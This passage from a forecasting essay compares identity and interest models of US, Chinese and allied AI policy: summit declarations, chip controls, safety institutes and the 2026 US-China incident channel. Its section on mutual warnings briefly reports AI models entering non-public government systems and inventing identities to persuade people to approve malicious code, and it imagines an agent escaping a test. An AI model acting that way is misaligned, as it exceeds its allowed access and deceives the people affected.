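The actual overlap was one country, fewer than chance would produce, which counts in favour of the bloc forecast. If Singapore accepts China's invitation, the overlap will still be only two. The American letter can't explain the low figure, because nearly all of these countries had signed one text or the other before Washington drafted the letter. Wealth may partly explain it, since Pax Silica recruited mostly among rich and middle-income economies and WAICO mostly in the developing world. A few countries may also have expected Washington's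 objection.

Roughly 130 countries have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation, so "two blocs" describes the world poorly. Southeast Asia is more divided than most regions. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have signed up to WAICO. Their regional association, ASEAN, has taken no position on either.

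The result also depends on which Chinese-led group a forecaster chooses. In 2015 Washington discouraged its allies from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based lender, but Britain joined anyway and many others followed. Of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, only the United States and Japan are not members of the bank. The bank offered its members contracts and a share in decisions about loans. WAICO has yet to offer rich countries anything comparable, so their absence from it doesn't show that they would refuse a better offer.

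China objects to making countries choose sides. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that China responded to the draft letter by arguing that forcing countries to choose would hinder progress and serve nobody. After the San Francisco signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

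The complaint about ideology would fit the T-12 proposal for a club of democracies much better than it fits Pax Silica, which has admitted two Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, particularly if Washington enforces the rule in its draft letter. China also has practical reasons to want overlapping membership, since Washington will find it harder to enlist countries that belong to both groups to help cut off China's supplies.

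## Who signed the AI summit declarations

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and each summit produced at least one text for governments to endorse. The identity-based prediction was that democracies would sign together and China would stay out. The interest-based prediction was that most states would sign texts that committed them to little, and that any refusals would come from states with AI industries to protect.

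The table below follows the official lists. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the list for Bletchley. For Seoul, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the leaders' declaration, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories of a separate statement that ministers agreed the next day. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the first list for Paris, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has the list for New Delhi.

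| Text | Content | US | China | UK | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and governments will study the risks together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | AI policy should combine safety, innovation and inclusion, and public safety bodies should work together | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
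| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Governments will work out at what point a model's abilities pose severe risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable, and the UN should host talks on governing it | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | AI's benefits should reach every country, with the help of voluntary initiatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

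Five countries each decided whether to sign five texts, making 25 decisions. Predicting that the four democracies would sign everything and China would sign nothing would have been right 19 times. Predicting that every country would sign everything would have been right 20 times, so using regime type made the forecast slightly worse.

A "no" doesn't always mean that a country refused to sign. Only ten countries and the EU took part in the Seoul leaders' text, so India may not have had the chance to sign it. China attended the ministers' meeting in person, so its absence from their statement looks more like a choice. Its form of government doesn't explain that choice, because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Rwanda all signed.

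### China at Bletchley Park

China could sign at Bletchley only because Britain invited it, and Britain did so because of China's AI capability. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, criticized her successor Rishi Sunak for the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy meant trying to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers" (Henshall 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later judged him right, because preventing catastrophic harm required China's cooperation even where its interests differed from those of democracies.

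The Chinese delegation called for cooperation on safety and a larger role for developing countries in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. The delegation also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks earlier. Reuters reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

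Bill Drexel, a researcher at CNAS, told Henshall that this remark referred to American chip controls, which BIS had tightened on 17 October. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which lets Chinese developers build on foreign work. Drexel thought taking part in safety talks might at least give China time to develop its own AI. He also suggested that Chinese leaders might favour strict international rules to slow the Americans down if they came to think China could not keep up.

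Some of the concern was probably sincere. A week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, joined foreign colleagues in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how a small group of such scientists and former officials gained influence in Beijing. Singer and colleagues think the leadership backed the group mainly to take part in global discussions, and less out of fear of AI.

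Each of these motives would have led China to sign, so its signature can't show which was the real one. The declaration also required very little. It let governments take different approaches according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" and set no limit on any model.

A forecaster working from interests could still have got China's decision wrong. The new chip controls gave China a reason to snub a summit hosted by a close American ally. But the governance initiative that China announced the next day showed that it wanted a part in writing the rules, and the initiative turned out to be the better indicator.

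### The American and British refusal in Paris

In February 2025 China signed the Paris text and the United States and Britain did not. The label "democracy" predicts all three decisions wrongly.

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Vance also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that partnering with authoritarian governments "never pays off in the long term".

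The United States had material reasons to refuse as well. The text called for "avoiding market concentration" in AI, and most of the companies with large market shares are American. It also supported a UN dialogue on AI governance, in which the United States would be one of 193 members. But the United States didn't object to everything in the declaration. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* points out that Vance's speech called for AI that creates jobs and raises wages, which is similar to the declaration's aims.

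Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had refused to sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address national security. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

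Many observers didn't believe Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the view that Britain was aligning itself with the new Trump administration to avoid tariffs. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites unnamed Labour sources who said ministers were holding back an AI bill to please Trump. By contrast, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests the refusal could be a defence of the safety agenda Britain began at Bletchley.

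The delayed bill counts against RUSI's reading. It would have required companies to hand over their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. A government that found the Paris text too weak on security had good reason to go ahead with such a law. But Britain did sign the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and a government simply copying Washington would probably have avoided the sustainability agreement. The evidence suggests that Britain had a real objection to the text but acted on it partly to please the White House.

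Alliance with the United States doesn't explain Britain's decision not to sign, since 29 of the 36 American treaty allies were on the first list of Paris signatories, including Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Much of this support was predictable, because the EU's member states had unanimously approved the statement for the EU on 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025).

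The interest-based prediction was only slightly more accurate. The United States had the most valuable AI industry to protect and refused to sign, as predicted. But China and France also had leading AI developers, and both signed.

### One country, two administrations

The United States changed presidents in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, while its constitution and alliances stayed the same. Singer and colleagues note that Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office. His vice president was in Paris three weeks later. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, so a forecaster had months of warning that a Trump administration would view a text on AI governance differently from Biden's.

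A change of president still can't be the whole explanation, because the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The Paris statement endorses the UN's plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, while the New Delhi text never mentions the UN. It refers instead to "national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures", and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in Paris. The new president changed which texts the United States would sign, and the Indian hosts wrote one that he could accept.

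This is a problem for any model that treats a state as one actor with one identity or one set of interests. A single probability that "the United States" will sign AI declarations would have been too low under Biden and too high at the Paris summit. The forecaster needs a separate estimate for each government and each kind of text. Moravcsik's domestic version of the interest model allows for this, because in it a state's interests depend on which groups the people in power represent.

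A narrower identity label, such as the governing party's ideology, also helps predict who signs. The word "inclusive" seems unlikely to reduce any American company's revenue, so an objection to it makes more sense as party ideology. The government's ideology also predicted which Latin American countries joined Pax Silica.

However, someone who forecast from the British parties' programmes would have wrongly expected the Labour government to sign in Paris. A Conservative government had hosted the Bletchley summit, and Labour won power in July 2024 after promising to regulate the most powerful AI models.

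### Military summits and UN resolutions

The AI summits leave out most military uses. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" there. India, a democracy, attended but did not endorse it.

At the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States signed. India again did not, and neither did China, though it sent a delegation. One passage called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China can't have objected to that principle very strongly, because Xi accepted it in a bilateral statement with Biden two months later.

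Spain hosted the third meeting in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, including Britain, France and Germany but not the United States or China. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits on military AI but don't want to hold back while their rivals press ahead.

The two rivals acted alike in The Hague and A Coruña, which counts against the identity model, but they split in Seoul as the labels predict. Brekelmans's explanation fits A Coruña best, since the countries with the most advanced military AI would give up the most by accepting limits. It fits The Hague less well. The text adopted there was general enough that neither power had to give up anything, but a forecaster would have had to know that before the meeting to predict the result.

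The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on non-military AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March the United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. In July China led the second, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

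Co-sponsoring a resolution goes further than letting it pass, because a country puts its own name on the draft. A forecaster who expected two blocs would not have predicted that the United States and China would co-sponsor each other's resolutions. But neither resolution was binding, and both appealed to developing countries, whose goodwill the two powers were competing for, so neither power had much to gain by declining to co-sponsor.

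### The network of safety institutes

The democracy label was most accurate for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The 2023 Democracy Index classes eight of the nine member countries as democracies and places Kenya between democracy and authoritarian rule.

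An interest-based forecaster who looked only at expertise would have wrongly predicted that China would be a member. China had more AI developers and safety researchers than most of the members, and its models would be among the most useful to test. It did not yet have a national institute, but neither did Australia, which did not announce one until a year after joining.

Forecasters also had six months' notice, because in May 2024 leaders in Seoul had endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which announced plans to cooperate on safety research. Every founding member except Kenya had endorsed it. In their main declaration, to which the statement was an annex, the leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", so the drafters were evidently thinking about regime type.

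Interests may explain part of China's exclusion too. Institutes test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and an adversary could use the results. Singer and colleagues describe American fears that technical cooperation would improve China's military capabilities. This explanation faces the difficulty Wendt raised about British and North Korean warheads, because the information becomes dangerous to share only once a government has decided who its friends are.

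At the Paris summit in February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its backers presented as China's version of a safety institute. They said they wanted to work with the other institutes. Two members of the network had already dealt with Chinese organizations separately. Singapore had tested models with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is part of the new association, and the British institute had contacted Chinese researchers. The label therefore predicted who joined the network better than who would work with China.

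### What a free signature reveals

An interest theorist could object that none of these declarations properly tests either model, because governments will sign regardless of their interests if signing requires nothing. The New Delhi Declaration is the clearest example. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Its endorsers include Russia, Iran, Cuba, Israel and Ukraine, and they numbered 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

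The objection is mostly right about signatures, but it makes refusals more informative. Suppose that a government that intends to act on AI risks signs 98 per cent of such texts, and one that doesn't signs 90 per cent. If a forecaster starts out thinking that either kind of government is equally likely, the probability that this one intends to act becomes:

- After a signature: 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52
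- After a refusal: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.17

The numbers are invented, but whenever nearly every government signs, a refusal changes the forecast a good deal more than a signature, which barely changes it. A government that refuses annoys the host and attracts bad headlines, so it presumably has a reason.

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris statement predicted some of its later actions. The statement had backed the UN's scientific panel on AI, and when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. In June it gathered signatures for its own AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation. Britain's refusal was a poorer guide, because a government may reject a text as too strong or too weak.

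The objection also weakens the evidence for the interest model here. The model's prediction that most states will sign texts that bind them to little is correct, but it would be equally correct if states acted from identity, habit or politeness.

### What governments did at home

Domestic policy is a better test than a signature, because it requires money or puts obligations on companies. Britain's record after Bletchley is the strongest. At the summit it announced the first national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues put the institute's annual budget at £50 million and its staff at more than 100. But the law to make testing compulsory was still only an "ambition" in Twycross's letter of July 2025.

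The United States announced an AI safety institute at the same time as Britain. Its founding director left soon after Trump took office, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name but keeping many of the institute's functions. The United States therefore still had a public body for testing models after refusing to sign the Paris text, and anyone who had predicted from Vance's speech that the institute would close would have been wrong.

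The French and Indian signatures at Bletchley were a poor guide to what the two countries' institutes would work on. Both countries had endorsed a warning there that advanced AI might become hard to control. Each announced an institute in January 2025, but according to Singer and colleagues, neither announcement discussed that possibility.

China's domestic policy matches the declarations it signed even less closely. It signed at Bletchley, but its rules for generative AI dealt mainly with politically sensitive content, and Singer and colleagues found no binding safety requirements for its most advanced models. China's institute appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

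China signed neither text at the Seoul summit but later adopted part of the summit's agenda. Companies in Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks, with thresholds at which they would act to reduce a model's risks. Zhipu was the one Chinese company among them. An industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry then drew up a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues attribute much of this to Chinese experts who had attended the international meetings and brought the ideas home. If they are right, a forecaster could learn more about China's later policy from its delegation list than from whether it signed.

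## American and Chinese agreements on AI risk

The United States and China have also negotiated over AI directly with each other, so an agreement needs only their consent. The identity-based prediction was that they would at most talk and make no joint commitments, while the interest-based prediction was that they would make narrow commitments on dangers they share, where neither gives up an advantage.

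### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so it counts as a joint commitment. Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier, so Xi was making a promise to a president about to leave office. The Dutch backed away from their servicing deal with the same outgoing administration, but servicing earns ASML money. Xi gave up very little by comparison, since China probably had no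 plan to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to launch intergovernmental talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the new channels would achieve much.

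On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. The Chinese side confirmed that AI had come up but did not publicly respond to the proposal.

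After Xi's visit, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue, which the White House called the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

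Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions that involve AI. If China accepts his description, the commitment is much broader than the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### Comparing the official accounts

The American and Chinese accounts of the May summit had already differed. Both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine.

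The September statements are much closer to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and their sentences on AI are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The table compares the September and November accounts.

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
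| Next session of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Agenda for November | Safety checks before release; human authority over consequential decisions | Risks and benefits, with no further detail |
| AI in military decisions | Humans must be involved | AI in general should stay under human control |

The agenda in the American column is Bessent's, and China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The disagreement over the name is harmless unless the two sides come to use it for different systems. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers use it only for machines that far surpass people. A Chinese official could therefore argue that an ordinary chatbot failure falls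 outside an "SI" channel.

The military commitment matters most, and so far only the American side has reported it. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), China's account of Shenzhen, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention armed forces. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's account reports that Trump wanted cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism.

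Bessent also described the commitment in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version might require an officer to approve every target an AI system picks. The last would allow an officer to order an attack and let the AI choose the targets. Armies already use AI to help choose targets, so they would have to change a good deal under the first reading and perhaps nothing under the last. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

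On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that could naturally have extended the Lima commitment to Russia. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it doesn't mention AI. It sets no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russian reluctance may explain why the declaration omits AI, so the omission is weak evidence about what Xi would accept.

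### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into an American hospital's computers. The September agreement does not make clear whether Beijing should report this. Bessent's proposal had a threshold, events that affect national security, but the published agreement refers only to "incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notification each side would give.

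The governments also haven't said who would staff the channel. Staffing affects how quickly the channel could work, because company engineers will usually be the first to notice an incident. Someone then has to tell the government, and an official has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. A channel between defence ministries would suit a suspected attack, while one between technical agencies would suit a faulty model. The governments haven't said what should follow an alert either, such as whether the sender must shut the system down, hand over technical records or answer questions. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

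It is also unclear whether the two countries held a session of the dialogue in November. On 11 November Bessent said they had launched it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He may have meant a first session or the September decision. Six days later EconoTimes still described the next exchange as due, with no date announced. By early December neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session or its results.

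The Shenzhen meeting may have replaced the November dialogue session. Bessent's list for November included human authority over consequential decisions, and he reported that the leaders had agreed on this principle. If the meeting did replace the session, the dialogue produced one principle and no procedures. A forecaster who asked in September whether the dialogue would meet by the end of November would now have trouble scoring the answer. The forecaster should have asked whether both governments would publish an account of a session.

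### Was cooperation unexpected?

The September agreement looks surprising given Vance's warning in Paris against partnering with authoritarian governments. But before 2026, few people seem to have published a probability for even a modest step such as an incident channel, so nobody can calculate how wrong the sceptics were.

The best-known published forecasts were about larger agreements. Aschenbrenner had dismissed the idea of a safety treaty. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China reach no deal on AI before 2028. No treaty yet limits what either country may build, so the events of 2026 don't refute these forecasts. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison did recommend in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 that the two countries begin talks on AI arms control, but they didn't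 predict that this would happen.

The record offers a better guide to what a careful forecaster would have expected. The American and Chinese presidents met three times between November 2023 and the end of 2025, and at two of those meetings they agreed on something new about AI. At the third, in South Korea in October 2025, they did not, although the Chinese account named AI as a promising area for cooperation. By the end of that year American officials were talking of as many as four meetings in 2026. If each had a one in three chance of producing an agreement on AI, which is lower than the record suggests, the chance of at least one would be:

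1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80

This estimate assumes that the meetings were independent, and they weren't. Both earlier agreements came under Biden. If Trump objected to such agreements in principle, he would have refused at all four meetings. A forecaster who gave even odds to that objection would have halved the figure to 0.40. Either way, it was reasonable to expect some agreement on AI, and only someone who started from the label "rivals" would have been astonished by it.

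The timing did surprise some specialists. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced one late that night. But the specialists knew about the American plan for an incident line, and the coming talks had been in the news since July.

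### Why rivals would warn each other

An accident with a powerful AI system could hurt both the United States and China, and so could a military response to an attack that never happened. Several incidents in 2026 made these risks easier to imagine. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither model was acting for a government. If a Chinese model had done the same to an American agency, officials in Washington might well have suspected the Chinese state.

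A warning helps because it changes what the other side believes. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Beijing would report 80 per cent of its accidents, and would falsely report 20 per cent of its attacks as accidents. The numbers are invented. The probability that the intrusion is an attack then becomes:

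- After a warning: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20
- After silence: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

Both governments gain from the first result, since China avoids retaliation for something it did not intend. The second is a less obvious drawback. Silence looks more suspicious once a channel exists, so a government whose companies are slow to notice their own accidents could be worse off for having agreed to one.

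Neither country gains a lead by failing to report an accident, so Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, that either side could gain by cheating, has little force here. A report might, however, reveal that a laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model could do. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

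Trump and Xi agreed in May to launch talks, before either incident became public, so the incidents don't fully explain the agreements. Fear of cyberattacks may have been enough by then. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities, and Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American officials planned to raise the issue of AI-directed cyberattacks in September.

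Another explanation also rests on interests but has little to do with AI risk. Trump and Xi wanted their meetings to succeed, mainly for the sake of trade, and they needed something to announce. The same officials negotiated the channel and tariffs. An agreement on AI incidents was easy to reach because it required no farmer or manufacturer to give anything up. The channel may remain only an announcement if this was the main reason for it. If the two governments mainly feared accidents, they should be working out the details by now, and there is little public sign that they are.

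### Evidence of distrust

Much of what happened fits the expectation that a democracy and a one-party state would distrust each other. ChinaTechNews reported that before the September summit, Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" to help the United States. Chinese commentators had argued in July that Washington wanted talks only because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

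The talks left out the subject that mattered most to China, export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, which Greer said were not up for discussion. BIS then released its rule on remote access to chips a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

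Most of this evidence fits the interest model equally well. A government that wants to stay ahead will keep chip controls out of a conversation about accidents, because relaxing them would give up an advantage. Two rivals of the same regime type would also be wary of each other. Xi himself described the problem in terms of power at the start of the Beijing summit, when he asked whether the countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). This is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one, regardless of how either is governed.

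Trump's speech in Shenzhen is weaker evidence of distrust toward China than it seems. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. But his administration had also refused to sign the Paris statement, which most of America's democratic allies supported, so his objection was to international rules and not particularly to China. That objection was compatible with wanting direct communication with China.

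The label is better at predicting how closely states cooperate. American and British government institutes have tested the same AI models together before release. The United States has offered China nothing comparable, although Chinese models are closer to the best American ones than British models are. Security interests and identity are hard to separate here, as they are in China's absence from the network of safety institutes.

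Distrust can also make a working channel useless. In the example above, suppose American officials come to believe that Beijing would send a false warning to cover 80 per cent of its attacks, instead of 20 per cent. A warning would then leave their estimate of the probability of an attack at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.50, the same as before they received it.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt that the incident channel would stay in use through the next quarrel over Taiwan. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. An interest theorist would say that China withholds communication as a bargaining tool because the United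 States values it.

The present warmth between the United States and China depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A president's departure might change how willing the two governments are to talk, even though it would not change either country's regime type or national interests.

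### The Moscow hotline

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate while their forces were on alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union remained ideological enemies after the crisis, but both saw the danger of a misunderstanding more clearly, so the agreement favours the interest model. A constructivist could answer that the crisis taught each side to see the other as a partner in avoiding war. That may be true, but no one could have inferred it from the label "communist".

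The 1963 agreement was also much more specific than the AI agreement. It set out the cable's route, a backup radio link and the equipment each side would provide. The governments first used the line in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

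Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on what they had to report until 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. By that precedent, an AI channel that is vague in its first three months has not yet failed. But a nuclear accident is much easier to define than an AI incident, and each government controlled its own weapons in 1963, whereas private companies run most of the AI systems that could cause trouble.

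### The next meeting

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Tariffs will probably take up most of their time, since their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

The meeting offers a fairly clear test of the military commitment. If China's account includes the principle that humans must take part in major military decisions, both governments will have put the agreement on record, as they did with the one in Lima. An interest-based forecaster should expect that China will probably state the principle, because doing so would require little of Beijing, while a forecaster who relies on the label should expect Xi to repeat his general line about human control.

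The incident channel needs a separate forecast. Neither country would give up an advantage in chips or models by naming an office to run the channel or defining a first category of incident, so both steps are plausible on the interest model. But they would take officials' time, and the subject matters less to either leader than tariffs and rare earths, so the forecast for Miami should be lower than the one for the end of 2027.

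## Scoring both approaches across the six cases

The table compares each model's prediction with what governments did. A model wins a row if it got more of the decisions right. The row is a draw if each model was right about a different part of the case. Neither model wins if a forecaster with no theory would have done about as well.

| Case | Prediction from the label | Prediction from advance indicators of interest | What happened | Better model |
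|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip sales to China | Limits stay or tighten | Limits loosen when American factories run short of Chinese magnets | Five tightenings and two loosenings since 2022 | Interests, narrowly |
| Controls by three allies | All three match American rules together | The less a country sells to China, the further it goes | The Netherlands and Japan restricted machines but still allow servicing; South Korea published no comparable list | Draw |
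| Chips for third countries | Democracies and allies get easier access | Access rises with investment pledges and falls with smuggling cases | An all-democratic top tier in January 2025, then large Gulf licences and new requirements for five democracies | Interests |
| Pax Silica | Democracies join and stay out of China's group | Countries with a large share of something scarce join | 21 of 25 members are democracies; one country is in both groups | Label |
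| AI summit texts | Democracies sign and China doesn't | Countries with leading AI companies refuse | China signed three of five texts and the United States four | Neither |
| American and Chinese agreements on AI risk | Talks only | Narrow commitments on shared dangers | A nuclear commitment in 2024 and an incident channel in 2026 | Interests |

The interest model did better in three rows and the label in one, but the first row was close. The prediction "stay or tighten" was right about five of Washington's seven changes. A forecaster who expected looser limits only during a magnet shortage would have been right about six, missing the H200 decision.

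### Where each model helps

A forecaster needs both models to predict which country Washington will treat as a rival, because China's government and its power together made it a target.

The interest model is clearly better at predicting when policy will change, although it gave weeks or months of warning and never a date.

For allies, the label predicted the direction of policy and interests predicted roughly how far it would go. A forecaster also needs to allow for governments that put off choosing a side. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and some freedom to manoeuvre between the United States and China. Tran argues that nobody knows which country's technology or rules will prevail, and that an early commitment could be hard to undo. These states therefore delay,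 align with one side only on some subjects, or mediate between the two.

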